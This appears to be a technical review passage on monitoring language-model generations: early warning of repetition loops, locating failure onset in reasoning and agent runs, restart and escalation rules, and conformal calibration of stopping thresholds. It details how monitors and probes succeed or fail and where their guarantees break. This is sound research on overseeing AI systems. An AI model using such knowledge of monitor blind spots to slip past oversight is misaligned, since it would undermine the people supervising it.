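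Neither study measured a model's forecast of its own success. Passing the test would not make such a forecast useful. A monitor that gives every attempt at a problem the same number and never changes it would pass, because it has no predictable changes. Both forecasters in the table above also pass.

### More confident but no more accurate

In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared changing forecasts with what eventually happened. They trained two agents from the same 35-billion-parameter model, one with PPO and the other with GRPO, both reinforcement learning methods. The agents researched future events on the web and, after each line of inquiry, wrote a summary that included their current probabilities. The table gives the average Brier scores at the first and last summaries.

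| Questions | PPO agent, first | PPO agent, last | GRPO agent, first | GRPO agent, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench (229) | 0.200 | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| FutureX (53) | 0.153 | 0.133 | 0.121 | 0.116 |
| Polymarket-Sim (126) | 0.177 | 0.147 | 0.187 | 0.153 |

Both agents became more confident on all three sets, and their forecasts also improved in five of the six cases. The exception was the GRPO agent on ForecastBench. Its average confidence in the outcome it favoured rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, but its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. If a calibrated forecaster moved every forecast from 69.8% to 74.9%, the expected score would fall from 0.211 to 0.188. The agent's rise of 0.007 over 229 questions could easily be chance, but its score did not improve as it should have with higher confidence, and someone who watched only the confidence would have thought the research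 was going well.

Large revisions can also move a forecast towards the actual outcome, as they did in these two cases. The GRPO agent gave a probability of 0.04 that anyone would say "leprechaun" in a television episode, then learned that a central character was half leprechaun and raised it to 0.94. The PPO agent gave a probability of 0.98 that Airbnb's share price would reach a certain level, because it had found a high enough price. It then noticed that the price might predate the period the question covered, and lowered its forecast in stages to 0.45.

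But the argument about alarms implies that such reversals should be rare. If forecasts of 0.04 are correct, at most about 4% of them (0.04 ÷ 0.94) can ever reach 0.94. Chai and colleagues chose the two cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often the agents reversed themselves.

The PPO agent's Brier score changed little over the last quarter of the research on any of the three sets. The agent had most of its useful information by then, which the first and last scores alone would not show.

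### PREWARN

When a failure begins at an identifiable token, called the onset, an evaluator can check whether an alarm came before or after it. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) presents a procedure for this called PREWARN. The paper distinguishes response classification, which gives a verdict on the finished text, from failure detection, which raises an alarm while the failure is under way, and from early warning, which raises one before the onset and is the only one of the three that leaves time to prevent the failure altogether.

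The procedure has three steps:

1. The evaluator chooses an error budget. In the main experiments it is a false-alarm budget of 5%, meaning that at most 5% of healthy responses may trigger even one alarm. The threshold is the lowest score that keeps the monitor within this budget on a validation set.
2. The monitor reads new responses token by token with the threshold fixed, and flags every token whose score reaches it. The first flag is the alarm.
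3. The evaluator compares the flags with the onset.

Among failing responses with at least one alarm, the early-warning rate is the share in which the first alarm precedes the onset. The lead is the median distance between the first alarm and the onset. Warning coverage is the share of the 256 tokens just before the onset that the monitor flags. A monitor can raise its warning coverage by flagging more text everywhere, so De Negri and colleagues also report how much it flags earlier in the response.

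If missing a failure may do more harm than a false alarm, as with harmful text, an operator could set a limit on missed failures instead of false alarms.

### Repetition loops

De Negri and colleagues applied PREWARN to repetition loops, in which a model repeats a pattern until it runs out of tokens. They sampled ten responses to each of 3,630 prompts from three chat models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. On the main test set, between 3.2% and 8.6% of the responses ended in a loop.

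Claude Sonnet 5 read the responses that hit the limit, decided which were loops and quoted the place where the repetition began. People then checked every such response in the test sets. They confirmed 97% to 99% of the loops but moved the onset in 8% to 26% of them. On Apertus, ten of the 139 confirmed onsets were between 380 and 1,250 tokens too late. An error like that makes a late alarm look like an early warning, so the main results use the human labels. Only one person read each response, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

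The main monitors were linear probes, trained to give high scores starting 256 tokens before the onset. An ordinary probe reads the model's unmodified activations. An adapted probe also uses small trained adjustments to the layers below it, which requires running a second, altered copy of those layers. The researchers compared both with simple rules that need no training. One rule flags the last token of any response that reaches the length limit.

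| Model and monitor | AUROC | Early-warning rate | Median first alarm | Warning coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, length only | 0.9990 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after onset | 0% |
| Apertus, repetition so far | 0.9983 | 27% | 230 after | 23% |
| Apertus, token entropy | 0.9971 | 11% | 536 after | 2% |
| Apertus, ordinary probe | 0.9994 | 66% | 172 before | 19% |
| Apertus, adapted probe | 0.9982 | 72% | 232 before | 58% |
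| Llama, ordinary probe | 0.9986 | 59% | 137 before | 9% |
| Mistral, ordinary probe | 0.9916 | 26% | 108 after | 3% |
| Mistral, adapted probe | 0.9952 | 39% | 44 after | 22% |

The length rule has an almost perfect AUROC, the highest of all on Llama and Mistral. But it can never warn of a loop, because it fires only after the loop has used up all the remaining tokens. Even random alarms had an AUROC between 0.88 and 0.90, because a response that runs to the limit has more tokens on which a random alarm can fall.

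The Brier score of a final verdict would be just as misleading. The length rule has no practical use as a monitor, but if its verdicts on Apertus were treated as forecasts of 0 and 1, they would score about 0.002, compared with 0.031 for a constant forecast at the base rate. That is a skill score of over 90%.

AUROC doesn't distinguish early warnings from late ones because it is calculated from each response's highest token score, wherever that token is. In a looping response, that token is usually deep inside the loop. When De Negri and colleagues kept only that token's score, almost all the early warnings disappeared but the AUROC did not change. Across the layers of Apertus, the AUROC of an ordinary probe stayed above 0.96, while warning coverage was seven times higher at the best layer than at the worst.

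The small differences in AUROC were fairly consistent between the validation and test sets, but they were a poor guide to early warning. Across 27 probes, the validation ranking by AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the test ranking by AUROC, but only 0.33 with the test ranking by warning coverage. Choosing probes by their warning coverage on the validation set worked far better, with a correlation of 0.94.

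De Negri and colleagues cite a parallel from medicine, a widely used model for predicting sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.87 over all its predictions, but 0.62 over those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis and 0.47 over those made before clinicians had begun to test or treat for it. The model seems to have relied partly on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

### How much the early warnings are worth

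On Apertus and Llama, the probes' median first alarm came 137 to 232 tokens before the loop began. On Mistral, the median first alarm came after the loop began for every probe, and the probes flagged text just before the loop about as often as earlier text. Mistral's activations may carry little sign of a loop until it begins. The probes still raised an alarm on 99% of Mistral's loops, so they are useful for detection.

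Adapted probes flagged more than twice as much of the warning window as ordinary ones but barely raised the early-warning rate. Most of the additional flags fell in responses that already had an early alarm, many of them long before the onset. An operator who acts on the first alarm gets most of the benefit from the ordinary probe, without the extra computation.

Length may again explain part of the early signal. Every probe flagged healthy responses more often as they grew longer, and on Apertus and Llama the loops usually began after most healthy responses had ended. Length does not explain the whole signal on Apertus, where the adapted probes flagged responses that would later loop at a higher rate, more than a thousand tokens before the onset, than they flagged healthy responses at any of their first 2,048 tokens. On Llama, the probes flagged healthy responses at the same rate once those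 responses were long enough.

How many false alarms are allowed also matters when failures are rare. Of 1,000 Apertus responses, about 32 would end in a loop. The ordinary probe would flag all of these, about 21 of them in advance, but it would also flag about 54 healthy responses. Most alarms would be false, which is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a second check that takes little compute.

Detecting a loop soon after it starts is nearly as good as warning of it in advance. The median loop on Apertus lasted 3,276 tokens, and a rule that counts repeated phrases caught it 187 tokens after onset. Stopping there would save roughly 3,100 tokens, compared with about 3,450 for the ordinary probe. Advance warning matters much more when the first few tokens of the failure do the damage, as with harmful text that a user reads as it appears.

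These lead times also depend on how the onset is defined. De Negri and colleagues put it at the start of the first cycle, before any text has repeated. If they had put it at the first repetition, every alarm would have come earlier relative to the onset, and some of Mistral's detections might have counted as warnings.

On prompts from two sources they had not been trained on, the ordinary probes still detected nearly every loop, but their early-warning rate fell to 20% on Llama and 12% on Mistral. The adapted probes transferred better.

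None of the three models is a reasoning model, and 4,096 tokens is short for one. De Negri and colleagues cite an earlier detector that warned of loops in reasoning models 1,306 to 1,872 tokens ahead. But its false-positive rates were 24% to 34%, and half of its test cases were loops, so its leads are not directly comparable.

### Failures with no clear beginning

A loop suits this kind of evaluation because a reader can point to its first token. The same is true of a harmful passage, an invented name or an unauthorised payment. The onset of a wrong final answer is harder to locate, and researchers disagree about whether it has one.

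Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, argue that the warning usually comes in time. They divided the reasoning of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on competition mathematics into paragraphs. Gemini 3 Pro then marked each paragraph as valid or as containing an error that prevented a correct answer, and people checked the labels. More than 85% of the transitions from a valid paragraph to an invalid one fell in the first 30% of the text, after which the model usually went on reasoning coherently from its mistake. Token entropy rose sharply at these transitions, so a monitor might detect the error as it happens.

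Their next experiment weakens the idea that these errors decide the outcome. The researchers had the model continue several times from the last valid paragraph. In just over 20% of the failed attempts, at least one continuation reached the right answer. In many of the others, the model probably could not solve the problem, so the attempt was likely to fail even before the marked error.

Bachmann and colleagues measured the chance of success by sampling 128 continuations from each of many prefixes. Even in correct attempts at AIME problems that a model solved only some of the time, this chance often fell and recovered. For Qwen3-32B, 18% of these attempts contained a sharp drop and only 36% improved steadily. For the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the figures were 41% and 15%. The drops often occurred when the model pursued an approach that didn't work and later abandoned it. A monitor that treated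 every sharp drop as the onset of failure would have raised false alarms on the attempts that contained one, even with perfect estimates of the chance of success.

Sometimes the text contains no error to mark. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) classified 697 reasoning traces with wrong answers. In 434 of them, the answer did not follow from the visible reasoning. In some of these, the model described a calculation without doing it, and in others it confirmed a number that had appeared before any counting began. In another 140 traces, the model kept checking its work until it ran out of tokens. That failure is closer to a loop, and an evaluator might be able to mark where it began. Some providers also show only a summary of the reasoning, so the mistake may lie in text that no outside monitor can read.

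When an agent's failure begins depends on how the onset is defined. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) look for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned a failure into a success. Three experts labelled 184 failed runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled these by discussion. The best automatic method found the right step only 14.2% of the time.

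Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude read 88 of those runs and mark the earliest error that led to the failure. In 37 runs, this error came before the experts' decisive step. Across all 95 failed runs in the study, the earliest error came at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a further 67% of the run later. An alarm a third of the way through a typical run would therefore be late if onset means the earliest error, and very early if it means the point where the failure becomes visible. Claude's labels are uncertain, since only one instance labelled each run and it rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95.

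Some of these failures had a cause outside the agents' reasoning. The experts' collection includes 58 failed runs of one system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter cut off the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that no agent had written.

Even without agreement on when a failure begins, an evaluator can set a maximum false-alarm rate and report what share of failures a monitor has caught after 1,000 tokens, 2,000 tokens and so on. This shows how much of the run remains when the alarm comes, but not whether the attempt could still have succeeded. Resampling from the prefix, as Bachmann and colleagues did, can estimate the chance of success, but at 128 continuations per prefix it is practical only for research.

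An early signal also has to lead to an effective response. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 31% of all runs, but none of the responses removed the error.

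## When to stop, restart or escalate

An operator who receives a forecast during an attempt can let the attempt finish, start a new one, or pass the problem to a person or a stronger model. The best choice depends on the forecast and the costs, and the costs determine which forecast errors matter.

### The restart threshold

Suppose the operator can check any finished answer, for example by running a program's tests, and keeps trying until one is right. A fresh attempt uses C tokens on average and succeeds with probability r. Let V be the expected number of tokens needed to get a right answer from fresh attempts. The first attempt costs C, and with probability 1 − r the operator has to begin again:

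V = C + (1 − r)V, so V = C/r

The current attempt needs K more tokens and has probability b_t of success. Finishing it costs K tokens, plus another C/r if it fails:

K + (1 − b_t) × C/r

Restarting now costs C/r. Continuing is therefore cheaper only when

b_t > Kr/C

If C is 10,000, r is 0.6 and K is 6,000, the threshold is 0.36. Restarting uses an expected 16,667 tokens. Continuing uses an expected 14,333 tokens if the current attempt has a 50% chance of success and 17,667 if it has a 30% chance. The tokens already used do not appear in the formula, because the operator cannot get them back.

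The Brier score penalizes forecast errors whether or not they change this decision.

| True chance | Forecast | Added to expected Brier score | Tokens wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.0100 | 1,000 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.0900 | 4,333 |

The first error adds more than twice as much to the Brier score as the second, but the operator loses nothing because they would have continued anyway. The second error puts the estimate on the wrong side of the threshold, so the operator finishes an attempt that wasn't worth finishing.

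The threshold falls as the attempt nears its end, reaching 0.06 with 1,000 tokens to go. It also rises with the problem's success rate. When 60% of a normal attempt remains, the threshold is 0.54 for a problem with a success rate of 0.9 and 0.06 for one with a success rate of 0.1. A forecast of 0.3 is then a reason to restart on the easy problem but to continue on the hard one.

Under this rule, a forecast based only on difficulty never justifies a restart, because it always equals r, and r is above Kr/C whenever the current attempt needs fewer tokens to finish than a fresh one.

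The derivation assumes that checking is free and reliable, that every fresh attempt has the same chance of success, and that tokens are the only resource used. It also requires an estimate of K. Wrong attempts tend to run longer, so an estimate based on the average length of past attempts will often be too low for the attempts most likely to fail.

### Waiting for more evidence

The formula compares restarting with finishing the attempt, but the operator could also continue briefly and decide again, so a forecast slightly below the threshold is not always a reason to stop. Suppose the forecast is 0.33, just below the threshold, and the next 500 tokens will show whether the true chance is 0.66 or zero. Finishing regardless would take 17,167 tokens on average. Generating the 500 tokens, then continuing only if the chance is 0.66 and restarting otherwise, would take about 14,400, which is fewer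 than restarting now.

*OS-Pruner* (2026) applies this idea to ending a chain of reasoning and taking the model's current answer. It uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that continues only when the expected improvement in the answer is worth the extra tokens, instead of stopping at a fixed level of confidence.

### Escalating to a person or a stronger model

In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a wrong answer a value of 0, a right answer 1, and the fallback a fixed value in between. Their rule stops an attempt as soon as its probability of success falls below the fallback's value. They prove that with perfect forecasts this is never worse on average than letting every attempt finish. They also prove that no other rule does better, but only by assuming that the model already generates the best possible text, in which case it would have little need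 for a monitor.

A small probe estimated the probability at every token from the model's activations. Each method stopped 90% of attempts at olympiad problems, and the table shows accuracy on the 10% that were allowed to finish.

| Model | No stopping | Best method using only the prompt | Best method at token 100 | Probe at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
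| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

Applying the probe at every token did much better than forecasting from the prompt, so the gain probably isn't all due to problem difficulty. Some of it could come from length, since a longer attempt has more chances to fall below the threshold, and the comparison has no length baseline.

Davidov and colleagues set the threshold so that it stops a chosen share of attempts, so these results depend only on how the probe ranks prefixes. If an operator instead sets the threshold from the value of the fallback, the probabilities themselves have to be accurate.

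### Risk-coverage curves

A risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted. In the ten-answer example, accepting only the five at 0.9 gives 50% coverage and a 20% error rate, while accepting all ten gives 100% coverage and a 40% error rate. Changing the forecasts to 0.8 and 0.4 would not move either point, because the order stays the same.

Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, report such points for agents that answer questions by querying a database of intensive-care records. No automatic check is available when the agent is in use, so the monitor has to decide whether to deliver each answer. A right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses λ points and a withheld one earns nothing. If p is the probability of being right, the monitor should therefore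 deliver when

p ≥ λ/(1 + λ)

This is known as Chow's rule. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on 2,101 new questions.

| Rule | Share of questions answered | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 84% | 52% |
| λ = 1, deliver at 0.5 or above | 38% | 27% |
| λ = 4, deliver at 0.8 or above | 17% | 14% |
| λ = 9, deliver at 0.9 or above | 3% | 5% |

At λ = 9, the answers earn about 0.03 × (0.95 − 9 × 0.05) = 0.015 points per question, which is statistically indistinguishable from refusing every question. The monitor prevents the heavy losses of the unmonitored agent, which scores −3.53, but it does so by withholding nearly every answer.

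A separate gate stops the agent when a question looks unanswerable from the database. Song, Ward and colleagues set a limit on its errors in advance, choosing the highest threshold that wrongly stopped at most 0.5% of the answerable questions in a calibration set. With about 2,090 such questions, the limit allows only ten mistakes, so the threshold depends on few cases. Meeting the limit on these questions also does not guarantee the same error rate on new ones.

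Stopping unpromising runs early saved 13% of GPT-4o's steps at λ = 1 without lowering its score. At the higher values of λ, it saved 42% of the steps, but refusing every question would have saved 100%.

The monitor worked best on agents whose failures were obvious. Its AUROC was 0.92 for Phi-4-mini, which got only 9% of its answers right. It was 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose failed runs looked more like its successful ones, and the question alone already gave 0.71. Song, Ward and colleagues warn that the signal may fade as agents improve.

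### Stopping at the first confident answer

Many stopping rules ask the model for a provisional answer after each step of reasoning and end the attempt when confidence in that answer is high enough. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (Li, He et al., 2026) tested a rule of this kind with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on four sets of difficult math problems. Accuracy was 0.44 with the stopping rule and 0.55 with full reasoning.

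If a rule stops at the first high confidence score, the risk of stopping on a wrong answer grows with each step. Suppose a wrong provisional answer has a 3% chance of getting a high score at each step, independently of the other steps. Over 20 steps, the chance of at least one high score is 46%. An ideal forecast would avoid this problem because about 90% of the attempts that reach 0.9 would go on to succeed. Real confidence scores are noisy, and a rule that stops on the highest scores tends to select those inflated by noise.

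Li and colleagues therefore combine how often the same answer appears over a window of recent steps with the average confidence in it. On five sets of mathematics problems, this gave 61.2% accuracy with 79% of the usual tokens. DEER, an existing single-step method, gave 57.9% with 84% of the tokens, and full reasoning gave 62.7%. The loss in accuracy from DEER is smaller than the loss in the first test, so how much accuracy single-step rules lose depends on how they are built and on the problems.

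Stopping rules also differ in what they assume about the answer. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) train a classifier to detect when a model first reaches the answer it will eventually give, whether right or wrong. Stopping at that point shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, but the classifier cannot identify which problems an operator should escalate. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) distinguishes committing to an answer from giving up and using a fallback.

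In *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026), the system stops and answers when the model's confidence reaches an upper threshold, and gives up when confidence falls below a lower one. The lower threshold rises during the attempt, so the model's confidence has to keep pace with it for the attempt to continue.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold from labelled examples so that the error rate on new cases stays below a target. The underlying score does not have to be a well-calibrated probability. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, use it to decide how much of a finished chain of reasoning to keep. With 199 labelled chains and a 5% target, their method, CROP, works as follows:

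1. A scoring model gives each step a risk score. The labels show which steps are wrong.
2. For any given threshold, CROP keeps each chain up to the first step whose score exceeds it. A chain counts as a failure if the part it keeps contains an error.
3. CROP chooses the highest threshold for which (1 + failures) ÷ (199 + 1) is at most 5%. At most nine chains may fail.
4. It applies this threshold to new chains.

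The proof ranks chains by their breaking point, the lowest threshold at which CROP would keep an error. If a new chain fails, its breaking point is among the ten lowest of the 200. A new chain from the same source as the others is equally likely to have any rank, so its chance of failing is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

The argument doesn't depend on the quality of the scores, so even random scores meet the target. These results are for school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The process reward model in the table is trained to judge individual steps.

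| Risk score | AUROC for wrong steps | Chains with an error in the kept part | Steps kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.50 | 4.3% | 27% |
| Surface features of the text | 0.71 | 4.9% | 40% |
| Process reward model | 0.87 | 5.1% | 82% |
| Process reward model plus other features | 0.88 | 4.5% | 63% |

Meeting the target therefore doesn't show how good a monitor is. It is more useful to compare how many steps each score lets the operator keep at the same error rate. A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that more steps are kept, since the score with the highest AUROC kept fewer than the process reward model alone. A single high score on a correct early step makes CROP discard everything after it.

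### What the guarantee does not cover

The 5% is an average over all chains from the same source. For chains of ten or more steps, the rate was 9.7% on two sets of arithmetic problems combined. On the most complex problems in one of these sets, it was 7.3%. This matters for monitoring because operators often care most about the longest and hardest attempts.

The average also includes chains without errors, and only about 14% of the chains in the two sets contained one. In those chains, CROP kept an error 30% to 38% of the time, depending on where the first error came. When errors are rarer still, CROP can meet its target even if it keeps every step. Cheung and colleagues left out a set of logic problems for this reason, since only 1.8% of its chains contained an error and the target was 5%.

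The proof also doesn't apply when new cases come from a different source than the calibration examples. After training and calibration on synthetic arithmetic expressions, CROP's error rate on GSM8K was 14.8%, almost three times the target. After training and calibration on GSM8K, its error rate on the arithmetic expressions was 5.1%, but the proof didn't guarantee that result. When the researchers calibrated CROP separately on each of six datasets, the rates were between 4.3% and 5.1%. An operator who changes the model, the prompts or the kind of task therefore needs new labelled examples.

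Even with the right source, CROP's guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can give a threshold with an error rate above the target. According to *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026), a method called Learn-then-Test instead keeps the error rate below the target with a stated level of confidence, such as 95%.

Learn-then-Test also works when a stricter threshold does not always reduce errors. CROP's proof requires that errors only rise or only fall as the threshold increases, which holds because a higher threshold can only add steps to the part CROP keeps. Stopping rules often lack this property, since a model that continues may replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found many models and datasets where the error rate both rose and fell as the threshold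 changed, so it used Learn-then-Test.

CROP cannot stop a run, because it works on finished chains. But it can help with restarting, because a model can continue from the steps CROP keeps instead of starting over. In five of eight combinations of model and dataset, this gave more right answers than any alternative, such as starting from the question alone or showing the model the whole chain.

### LYNX

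*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı and colleagues, 2025) applies conformal calibration during generation. Whenever the model writes "hmm", "wait" or "alternatively", a probe estimates whether stopping there would give the right answer. To train the probe, the researchers cut off reasoning chains at these cues, made the model answer immediately and checked whether the answer was right. The user chooses a confidence level c, and in the experiments the model stopped early less often at higher levels.

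| Model and test | Full reasoning | c = 0.95 | Tokens saved | c = 0.70 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, MATH-500 | 68.0% | 76.2% | 36% | 60.2% | 73% |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 91.0% | 90.8% | 22% | 79.8% | 50% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 63.3% | 19% | 46.7% | 41% |
| QwQ-32B, CommonsenseQA | 84.6% | 84.9% | 25% | 84.4% | 61% |

The researchers calibrated the thresholds only on MATH problems. The savings carried over well to CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday multiple-choice questions, but not to the harder AIME problems. AIME has only 30 problems, so the drop is two problems at c = 0.95, but seven at 0.70.

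Akgül and colleagues state that the method limits the share of exits that are wrong to about 1 − c. But the rule they give sets the threshold using only cues where stopping would have been right, so it instead limits how often the model misses a safe chance to stop. As written, the rule would also produce more exits at higher values of c, while their results show fewer. Their worked examples suggest a different rule, in which the model stops only when the probe can rule out that stopping is unsafe.

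Even that rule would limit the share of unsafe cues that trigger an exit, not the share of exits that are wrong. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cues are unsafe and the limit is 10%. The model can then stop at up to 90 unsafe cues. If it stops at all 90 and at 80 of the 100 safe ones, 90 of its 170 exits (53%) are wrong. An operator therefore needs to know whether a guaranteed rate is a share of unsafe cues or of exits.

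### A fixed error rate or a Brier score

An operator who can tolerate a 5% error rate learns more from the share of answers a monitor can accept at that rate than from the monitor's Brier score. With the training method CoCA, for example, that share rose from zero to about half while the Brier score improved only slightly.

However, a result at one error rate is a poor guide to results at another. Wang, Suresh and colleagues compared several stopping signals and found that the most efficient one changed with the target error rate. The result also depends on the mix of problems, and at strict targets it is based on only a few errors.

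The Brier score remains the better choice for a developer who supplies forecasts to many users whose decision thresholds are unknown, because it averages the loss over all possible thresholds. A user who can accept 20% would learn very little from the coverage at 5% alone.

A single operator can also face many thresholds, for example when deciding whether to restart. Suppose the operator checks an attempt once, at a random point, and the remaining tokens fall evenly from C to zero. With r = 0.6, every threshold between 0 and 0.6 is then equally likely. The expected waste is proportional to the squared difference between the forecast and the true chance, after lowering any value above 0.6 to 0.6. A forecast of 0.4 for an attempt with a 0.3 chance wastes about 139 tokens on average. A forecast of 0.8 for an attempt with a 0.95 chance wastes none, because both count as 0.6. The appropriate measure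 here is therefore a Brier score limited to the range from 0 to 0.6.
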